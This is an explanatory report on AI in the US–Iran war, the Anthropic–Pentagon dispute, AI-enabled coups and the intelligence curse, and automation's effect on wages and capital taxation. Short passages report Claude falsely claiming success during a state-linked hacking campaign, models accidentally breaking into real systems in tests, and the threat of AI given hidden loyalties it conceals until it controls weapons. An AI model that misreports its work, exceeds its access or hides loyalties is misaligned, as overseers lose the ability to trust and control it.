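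Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language features, which let analysts query the data in plain English. Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). It is unclear how many targets Claude itself found. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* links Claude to roughly 1,000 target suggestions on the first day, but according to CSIS, image-recognition models do the basic detection.

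By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. Maven had made targets easy to find, but the United States needed more than targets to win. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

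### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed 156 people, including 120 children, according to O'Connor. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

American databases still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard base. The school had stood behind its own walls since about 2017, and satellite images from 2018 show a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day.

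People who know the case disagree about how much AI had to do with it. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated records, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources instead said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different software. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people.

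AI probably made the mistake at Minab harder to catch, although it did not create the false record. Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and the pace of the attack left less time to confirm each target. People can make the same mistake without AI, as in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for another building. Lawfare argues that AI magnifies old sources of error because it lets the same number of people strike more targets.

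The Pentagon had meanwhile cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and none of these teams reviewed the Minab site. This left far fewer people to check a much larger number of targets. AI might also help with the checking. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and it has reportedly caught some anomalies.

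By 26 November the Pentagon had published none of its findings. As of October, the investigation had been nearly complete for months and officials were holding back the findings until after the midterm elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a partisan account of another Bloomberg report. Most of what is public about AI's part in the strike therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect themselves or their departments. Experts commissioned by the UN's human rights body found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

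Torpey also mentions a case in which AI did supply the false information. A chatbot told a special operations analyst that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts of a nuclear weapon to Iran, and American forces nearly boarded the ship.

### Cyber operations

The strongest models can find unknown security flaws in widely used software and carry out long break-ins with little human help. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but the hackers got into only a few of their targets, and Claude sometimes falsely reported success. In 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally broke into real systems during tests, which suggests that later models need even less help.

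Developers and governments have responded by deciding who may use the strongest models first, as they did with Claude Mythos. This gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use similar models. The head start is probably short, because open-weight models are only months behind.

Early access is also a form of influence. When a selected company repairs a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people abroad. But the update doesn't help a foreign hospital or ministry that runs its own unusual software, which has to ask an American company, and perhaps the American government, for access. An intelligence agency with early access could also keep the flaws it finds secret and use them. Agencies did this long before AI, so they could plausibly do it with AI too. There is no public evidence that AI has given any state a decisive advantage in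 cyber operations.

### Who can refuse whom?

In July 2025 the US defence department gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

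On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from the department and its contractors, or consider using the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The court noted that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is essential to national security. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

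American forces attacked Iran the next day with Claude still in their systems. The department could not replace it quickly, because few models had approval to run on classified networks. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would never be again. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified work.

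Anthropic couldn't withdraw Claude from the war either. Its restrictions existed only in the contract, with no technical means of enforcement, and it could not see directly how the military used its model. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. A developer that supplies a model for someone else's secure computers still owns the weights but gives up most of its control over their use.

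Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about the government's retaliation, partly because the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a legal brief. In August the California court ruled one label unlawful, finding that the department could choose its suppliers but had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label in September by two votes to one. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", whereas the California court had found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system.

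Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In late November, Morse expected the court to agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Anthropic could afford to refuse because the contract's full value was little more than the company earned on an average day in the third quarter. The ban on dealing with defence contractors was a much bigger threat, since many of Anthropic's suppliers and customers also work for the Pentagon. A smaller developer, or one that depended on government sales, would probably have given in.

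A refusal also achieves little when somebody else will do the work. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon took its place. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. By then the unit had reportedly begun moving the data elsewhere. A refusal has the most effect when the supplier has no close rival, but AI suppliers rarely go more than a few months without one.

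Foreign governments are in a weaker position than Anthropic because they cannot so easily sue to regain access to an American service. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to pressure it, and the satellite company Maxar suspended Ukrainian accounts on a US government service for satellite images. The images were not AI, but a targeting system is of little use without recent ones. That year the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court also lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court as a whole.

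NATO allies also use Maven. Washington is not publicly known to have turned off an ally's AI during a war, but the Ukrainian case makes it plausible. An open-weight model would only partly protect an ally, because the ally would still need its own satellites or another supplier of intelligence.

### When rulers no longer need people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove one of the oldest limits on political power, the need for other people's cooperation. Anyone seizing or running a country needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders, and enough people to keep working. When they refuse, a coup can collapse, as one did in Moscow in August 1991, when troops did not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could fight, plan and administer, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

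Suppose a plot needs *n* people, each of whom has an independent chance *r* of refusing or exposing it, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If *r* is 1 per cent, a plot that needs 200 people has a 13 per cent chance of going ahead, and one that needs 20 has an 82 per cent chance. These figures are simplified, since real people influence each other and many coups survive a few refusals, but a plot that needs fewer people is clearly more likely to go ahead.

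Davidson and colleagues describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state or a company could openly replace staff with AI that obeys only the person in charge. Someone involved in building the AI could give it a loyalty that it would hide until it controlled something important, such as weapons. Or a few people could have sole access to a model that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and that no single person or small group control the strongest models.

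Both sides in the Anthropic dispute relied on a version of this argument. Amodei had written a month earlier that democracies needed firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The government feared that a private company might secretly design a military model to disobey. A limit that stops a president from misusing an army's AI also gives whoever sets it some power, so it matters who can inspect the model and whether the rules are public.

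Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, and today's AI could not support one. Maven replaced analysts, but people still flew the aircraft, loaded the missiles and guarded the bases. Opponents of a coup would also have AI, and could use it to expose the plot or keep services running. Such a coup is most plausible if one group secretly gains a large lead in AI, or if an army buys robots that obey one commander before anyone has written rules for them.

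### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe a slower danger that needs no coup. Rulers of oil states can live off wells that employ few people, so they have less reason to educate, tax or listen to their citizens. AI could give governments and companies a similar income. Once machines did most of the valuable work, their owners would lose the financial reason to invest in everyone else. Drago and Laine assume only that powerful people respond to incentives, not that anyone is malicious.

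If $1 of spending on schools eventually raises national income by $3 and the government taxes that increase at 40 per cent, it gets $1.20 back, so even a selfish ruler would build schools. If AI does most jobs and the same dollar raises income by only $1, the government gets back 40 cents, and school funding depends on voters or goodwill. Workers would also have less bargaining power, since a strike does little harm to an employer who doesn't need them.

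To prevent this, Drago and Laine want technology that protects against AI disasters without concentrating control, AI tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and stronger democratic institutions while citizens still have influence.

### Is the resource curse real?

The argument relies on the "resource curse", the idea that oil and minerals often make a country's government worse. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. Oil money seemed to let governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

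Such a comparison can mislead because bad government may drive away other industries and leave a country dependent on oil, or oil may happen to lie under countries that were already autocratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed individual countries over long periods, some since the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil from foreign companies that had kept much of the profit.

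Some of the cleanest evidence comes from Brazil, where towns receive offshore oil payments based largely on their position along the coast. Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, found that towns with more oil money reported much higher spending, but that residents saw little improvement in services. This shows that such money can be wasted, but waste by town governments is only limited evidence about dictatorships.

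If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the income from AI. At present that income is small and goes mostly to private companies. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue equals about a third of 1 per cent of American output, whereas oil has usually supplied more than half of the Saudi government's revenue. An intelligence curse like the one associated with oil would require AI income to become a large part of public revenue. A government that relied on taxes from three or four AI companies might also listen to them more than to voters.

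Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. When it found large oil reserves in 1969, it already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and citizens who were used to paying taxes. It now takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits in tax, saves the money in a public fund and aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund each year. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, found that resources slowed growth mainly in countries with weak institutions.

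That is only partly encouraging for rich democracies, because oil didn't replace Norway's workers. They kept working, paying taxes and serving in the army, so the government still needed them and their institutions stayed strong. AI that replaced most workers would remove part of what made those institutions strong. The experience of oil states therefore shows that good institutions can handle a large inflow of easy money, but not whether they would survive if the state no longer needed people's work.

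### Why the best model may not be enough

Sceptics reply that a country gets power from using a technology widely, not from owning the best version. Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that the United States overtook Britain largely because it trained more ordinary engineers and spread machinery through more industries, even though Britain and Germany made many of the important inventions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, because organisations must change how they work and people remain responsible for risky decisions.

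Physical force matters as well. A company with the best model still depends on a power line that the state can cut and a building that the police can enter. The American military had the best AI available but could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Access to a leading model would not give a small country an air force.

But adoption can be fast when an organisation wants the technology badly enough. Palantir says the number of Maven users has doubled every six months for more than two years, and CSIS infers that it rose from 20,000 in May 2025 to roughly 80,000 about a year later. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget.

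The sceptical argument also works better for rivalry between countries than for a seizure of power within one. A president or general who already commands an army has the weapons, the bases and the power lines. The people who operate them may not obey, but AI could eventually replace those people.

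## Who gains and who loses income if AI becomes the main form of capital?

If AI could do nearly all kinds of work, its owners would gain the most, because a larger share of each year's income would go to capital. Workers' share would fall, but their wages could still rise. In the United States, workers' share is already at its lowest since the official series began in 1947, although most of the fall came before generative AI.

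### Ten times as much capital

Economists often describe production with a constant-elasticity function:

*Y* = (*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *a* is a fixed weight on capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. (When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*).) If capital and labour each earn what their last unit adds to output, capital's share of income is

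*aK*^ρ / (*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ)

Suppose capital starts with a third of income, so the ratio of capital's income to labour's is 0.5. If capital per worker grows tenfold, this ratio changes by a factor of 10^ρ, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ and σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.05 and capital's share of income falls to about 5 per cent. At an elasticity of 1, the share stays at 33 per cent. At 1.5, the ratio rises to 1.08 and the share rises to about 52 per cent.

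| Elasticity (σ) | Capital share | Output | Wages | Capital owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | × 1.4 | × 2.0 | × 0.2 |
| 1 | 33% | × 2.2 | × 2.2 | × 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 52% | × 2.7 | × 1.9 | × 4.1 |

Wages roughly double in every row, even the last, where labour's share of income drops from 67 to 48 per cent. The average wage is labour's share multiplied by output per worker, so it can rise while the share falls if output per worker grows enough. Capital owners' income varies much more. At an elasticity of 0.5, they have ten times as much capital, but their total income from it falls to a fifth of what it was.

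In this model, adding capital never lowers wages. Wages can fall when an invention lets machines take over tasks that only people could do before, because the invention changes the production function.

### Piketty's thesis, revised

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars or strong redistribution interrupt it. Rich people save more of their income than poor people and earn higher returns, partly because they can afford better advisers. Their share of all capital therefore keeps growing.

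Trammell and Patel replied in December 2025 that Piketty was probably wrong about the past. Capital and labour have been complements, so when the rich accumulated more capital, returns fell and wages rose, as in the first row of the table. If capital had been a good substitute for labour, capital's share of income would have stayed roughly constant for centuries only by coincidence. Inventors have also mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck.

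Piketty's evidence for easy substitution was that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century, when capital's share of income was also lower. Trammell and Patel point out that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who found that the pattern reverses after one excludes housing and properly accounts for depreciation and changing prices.

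Full automation would remove the check on inequality, because robots would stay useful however many there were. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. They make no claim about when this will happen, but they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for machines that could do all human work was just after 2100, with a 25 per cent chance by 2058. AI has advanced a great deal since that survey.

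The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone's wealth earned the same rate of return, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

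The true figure would probably be even higher, because about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in their homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. The poorer half also own only 1 per cent of the public company shares that American households hold, while the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent.

### Private companies, heirs and poor countries

Most people can't invest in a young company before it lists on a stock exchange, and Trammell and Patel expect this to matter more as AI spreads. In the United States, unlisted firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. One reason is that more of a company's value now lies in secret technology, which small investors can't assess.

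Even a modest gap in returns adds up. If a rich family earns 10 per cent a year and an ordinary saver earns 7 per cent, and both reinvest everything, the family's fortune grows four times as much over 50 years. Anthropic's listing in 2026 is a partial counterexample, since anyone with a brokerage account can now buy its shares. But by then the early growth had gone to its founders, staff and private backers, though owners of Amazon shares had a small indirect stake.

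Inheritance would also matter more. At present, young people save part of their wages and live on those savings in old age. Their capital raises the wages of the next generation, who can then start saving too. If wages became a trivial part of income, people would have little to save unless somebody gave them capital. A child's prospects would depend on how much wealth their parents passed on, and an heir who spent their whole inheritance could not earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending it all.

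Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up. On average they have grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years, because they could import machines and methods that made their underused workers much more productive. This advantage would disappear if machines didn't need workers. Suppose one country has $200,000 of capital per person, another has $10,000, and both earn the same return and reinvest the same fraction of it. The first will stay 20 times as rich as the second for as long as those rates remain equal.

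Natural resources would help some countries, as oil has helped the Gulf states attract data centres. But resources bring in only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Foreign companies could build robot factories in a poor country, but most of the profit would go abroad unless the government taxed it. People there might still become richer in absolute terms, since imported goods would be cheaper.

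### Would people still pay for human work?

Some goods are valuable partly because a person makes them. A robot might play the violin perfectly, but some of the audience would still prefer a human violinist. Trammell examines whether such preferences could keep labour's share high in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He starts with an example in which they do:

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

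Here *u* is a person's satisfaction, *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* is the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can add at most 10 units of satisfaction, and human-made goods, such as concerts, at most 1.

Prices depend on how much satisfaction the last unit adds, which is 10*e*^(−*K*) for machine-made goods and *e*^(−*L*) for human-made ones. If *L* stays at 1, human work's share of spending rises from 9 per cent when *K* is 1 to 52 per cent when *K* is 5 and 99 per cent when *K* is 10, because machine-made goods become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing.

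Trammell nevertheless doubts this will happen, partly because other things besides human work will stay scarce. Nobody can make more natural beaches or historical artefacts. People and governments may also keep buying machine-made goods to outdo each other. An army needs more drones when its enemy has more, however many it already owns.

A human performance also takes up an evening the listener could spend on something else, and machines may offer far better entertainment. Some passengers already prefer driverless taxis, and Trammell thinks rich people with that preference wouldn't take a taxi with a driver even if it were free.

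His most persuasive reason is that companies keep inventing new products. Original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth now because competitors developed other popular drinks. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses and cheese and would spend everything on singers, but people went on to buy new products such as cars and smartphones. The American arts, entertainment and recreation sector is only 1.1 per cent of the economy, and its wages are less than 0.6 per cent.

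Trammell concludes that a preference for human work will probably slow the fall in labour's share of income but won't reverse it. Such preferences are hard to predict, and he concedes that people still pay more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch computers. Much may depend on nursing and teaching, which are far larger than the arts. People pay for human nurses today partly because no machine can do the job, and nobody knows how many would still insist on a human if a machine could do it. If labour's share stayed high only because a few stars earned fortunes, typical workers would gain little.

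### When more intelligence stops helping

Kording and Marinescu base their argument about physical bottlenecks on a formula that combines the output of physical tasks, *P*, with that of intelligence tasks, *I*:

*Y* = (τ*P*^ρ + (1 − τ)*I*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In their baseline, the elasticity of substitution between *I* and *P* is 0.6, which makes ρ about −0.67, and the weight on physical output, τ, is 0.2. If *I* grows without limit while *P* stays fixed, *I*^ρ shrinks towards zero and output approaches τ^(1/ρ) × *P*, or about 11 times *P*. The table applies their formula to an economy where *P* and *I* both start at 1.

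| Intelligence output | Total output | Intelligence sector's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 46% |
| 100 | 8.7 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 4% |

The limit still allows the economy to become eleven times as large, which would be a huge change. But a growing share of income goes to the suppliers of physical inputs, including workers and the owners of land, buildings and machines, while AI becomes less valuable to own because it is no longer scarce.

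Wages depend on how automation proceeds. In the baseline simulation, the stock of AI is fixed and machines gradually take over the intelligence tasks. Wages first rise, because the economy produces more, and then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's weights to illustrate this pattern, so the simulation isn't a forecast. If physical output has a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.2, wages rise throughout.

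If the stock of AI doubles every six months during a five-year automation, wages also rise throughout and then level off. If it doubles only every two years and the elasticity of substitution is 1.33, wages dip before the intelligence tasks are fully automated but can then grow without limit. Easy substitution is therefore worse for workers during automation but possibly better for them afterwards.

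All these scenarios hold physical capital fixed, and cheaper robots would weaken that assumption. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, but the decline has slowed. The argument for levelling off is strongest while AI remains much better at office work than at physical work such as plumbing.

### Does labour's share have to approach zero?

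In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that Trammell and Patel treat an extreme case as the natural outcome. He says that when capital can easily substitute for labour, capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 per cent. A 100 per cent share would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task or a stock of capital that grows for ever relative to labour.

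Capital keeps growing only while an additional machine earns enough to cover its depreciation and the return savers require. Albrecht suggests that savers need 3 to 5 per cent a year and that advanced AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value each year. An additional machine would then have to earn at least 33 per cent of its price each year, however many machines there already were. If the return fell below that, capital would stop accumulating, perhaps when its share of income was 70 or 80 per cent.

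Albrecht is right that easy substitution alone doesn't reduce labour's share to zero. But obsolescence slows the growth of computing power less than the 33 per cent suggests. A chip loses value largely because the same money now buys a better one, so the world's computing power can grow quickly even when its dollar value doesn't.

Even in his middle case, where capital's share of income rises from a third to three-quarters, output per worker would have to grow 2.7-fold to keep the average wage from falling.

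### What has happened to pay so far?

American workers received 53.0 per cent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the previous year, hourly pay rose 1.0 per cent after inflation, more slowly than output per hour, which rose 2.1 per cent.

Employees' pay and benefits also fell to 49.6 per cent of all US income in the quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half. The 49.6 per cent figure is lower than the bureau's partly because it covers the whole economy and leaves out the self-employed. Corporate profits reached a record share of income in the same quarter, according to International Business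 Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

AI can't have caused most of the decline. Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reports that labour's share in the bureau's series was 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from weaker bargaining power, older kinds of automation, and changes in how businesses record income.

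The AI boom might explain some of the latest drop even if AI has not replaced any workers. Nvidia's profit alone is running at about 1 per cent of US nonfarm business output, although it earns part of that abroad.

Productivity doesn't yet show an obvious effect of AI either. Output per hour has grown 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle, but 2.2 per cent is also the average since 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent gains predate AI, according to *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026).

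Studies of particular tasks have found that AI raises productivity by 15 to 56 per cent, but Kording and Marinescu cite much smaller effects across whole economies. In Denmark, workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time, and firms that adopted them employed as many people as before. In a US survey in late 2024, the time saved was 1.4 per cent across all workers. Both figures are for chatbots, which can do much less than the agents of 2026.

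### Are young workers losing out?

The best evidence that AI has affected jobs comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026) used these records to follow employment up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as customer service, employment was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

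The 19 per cent is a gap between employment in the more and less exposed jobs, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs to AI. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 10 per cent, for example, a 19 per cent gap would mean that employment in the exposed ones had fallen by 11 per cent. Employers mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing the ones they had, according to Huxiu's *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (2026), a Chinese article on the study. In the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the change was mainly in the number of jobs, not in pay.

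The gap has widened from about 15 per cent in July 2025, and a slump in technology companies doesn't seem to be the only cause. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the pattern remains when researchers exclude that industry or control for interest rates and remote work. A second study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found a decline in junior employment.

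But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare people with similar education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. Part of the gap also appeared before generative AI was widely used. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain from 2022. ChatGPT was not released until November 30 of that year, so something else must have started at least some of the decline.

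Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI on recent graduates' unemployment in the US government's household survey and didn't find one. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education, and compared their unemployment rate in June, July and August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. The rate had not jumped, nor had it risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion.

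Both studies may be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in exposed occupations without raising unemployment. The household survey also includes relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment. Most likely, AI has made some professions harder to enter but has not yet made it much harder to find a job of any kind.

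In the simpler versions of Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if the share of people in intelligence work falls. In the ADP data, employment has grown at roughly the same rate in occupations more and less exposed to AI since 2022, which suggests that AI hasn't reached the point where it could lower wages in this way.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes and the money going to people who own little. Once most income comes from capital, they argue, no other measure will keep both wealth and income from becoming extremely unequal. Taxes on land and other natural resources are harder to avoid, but they can't raise more than the 5 per cent or so of income that resources bring in.

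Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying a tax on profits. Suppose savers insist on earning 5 per cent after tax. If the government takes half of all profits, savers will invest only in machines that earn at least 10 per cent before tax. Companies will then build fewer machines, and each worker will produce less.

The tax's effect on wages depends partly on how fast the machines lose value. With a one-third capital share, an elasticity of 1 and machines that lose 5 per cent of their value a year, wages would eventually fall by about 18 per cent. If the machines lost 30 per cent a year, as AI chips might, wages would fall by only about 6 per cent, because the tax would be small compared with the cost of replacing them. In both cases workers would lose somewhat more in wages than the tax raised.

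This result assumes that savers stop investing as soon as they earn less than 5 per cent. Some very rich people would probably keep saving anyway, because they already have more than they can spend, and they would then bear more of the tax. Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would slow growth, but they think the tax is worthwhile anyway.

They are more worried that capital will move abroad. At a return of 5 per cent, an investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one. At a return of 100 per cent, which fast automation might allow, the same shift takes a year. A low-tax country could then grow so large that others wouldn't dare impose sanctions on it.

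A tax on large inheritances would do less to discourage saving. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so they would probably have saved it even with the tax. Governments could also tax consumption at a flat rate and pay the proceeds back in equal amounts. That wouldn't discourage saving, but it would leave the ownership of capital as concentrated as before.

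### Taxing compute

A compute tax would charge data centres for each hour that a chip runs. A tax of 25 cents per H100-equivalent per hour, about a tenth of the rent on an H100, would have raised roughly $30 billion a year, or about $90 per American, if all the chips in the United States at the end of 2025 had run continuously.

While chips are scarce, their owners would pay most of the tax, because customers already pay as much as they are willing to. Over a few years, the tax would lead companies to build fewer chips, and customers would then pay more of the tax through higher prices.

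The main objection to the tax is that it makes every use of AI more expensive, whether the AI replaces a clerk or helps a doctor find a tumour. The tax also takes as much from a start-up that loses money as from a very profitable company. Data centres could move abroad and still serve American customers, unless the government also taxed imported AI services.

A narrower tax might avoid some of this. Kording and Marinescu suggest taxing virtual substitutes for physical goods and in-person services while automation is under way, to protect the jobs that displaced workers move into. Officials would have to decide what counts as a substitute, and people who can't afford a human tutor or therapist would pay more for the virtual one.

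### Owning a share of the machines

A government could instead buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to its citizens. A tenth of Nvidia's recent profit is about $26 billion a year, or roughly $75 per American. The payments would grow if AI took over more of the economy, which is when workers would need them most. If AI fell short of expectations, the payments would be smaller, but workers would still have their wages.

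The government could buy the shares at market prices, which would take nothing from the companies, but it would need to raise a lot of money. It could instead demand shares in return for help, as the United States did in 2025 when it took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. If it took shares without paying, founders and investors would have less reason to start companies, as with any other tax on capital.

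The more serious objection is that a public fund would make the state an owner of the companies it regulates. A government that relies on AI dividends has less reason to enforce safety rules or break up a monopoly. It also depends less on its taxpayers, as in some oil states. Giving each citizen shares directly would avoid some of that danger, but people could sell them, and those who did would have no dividends to live on if wages later collapsed.
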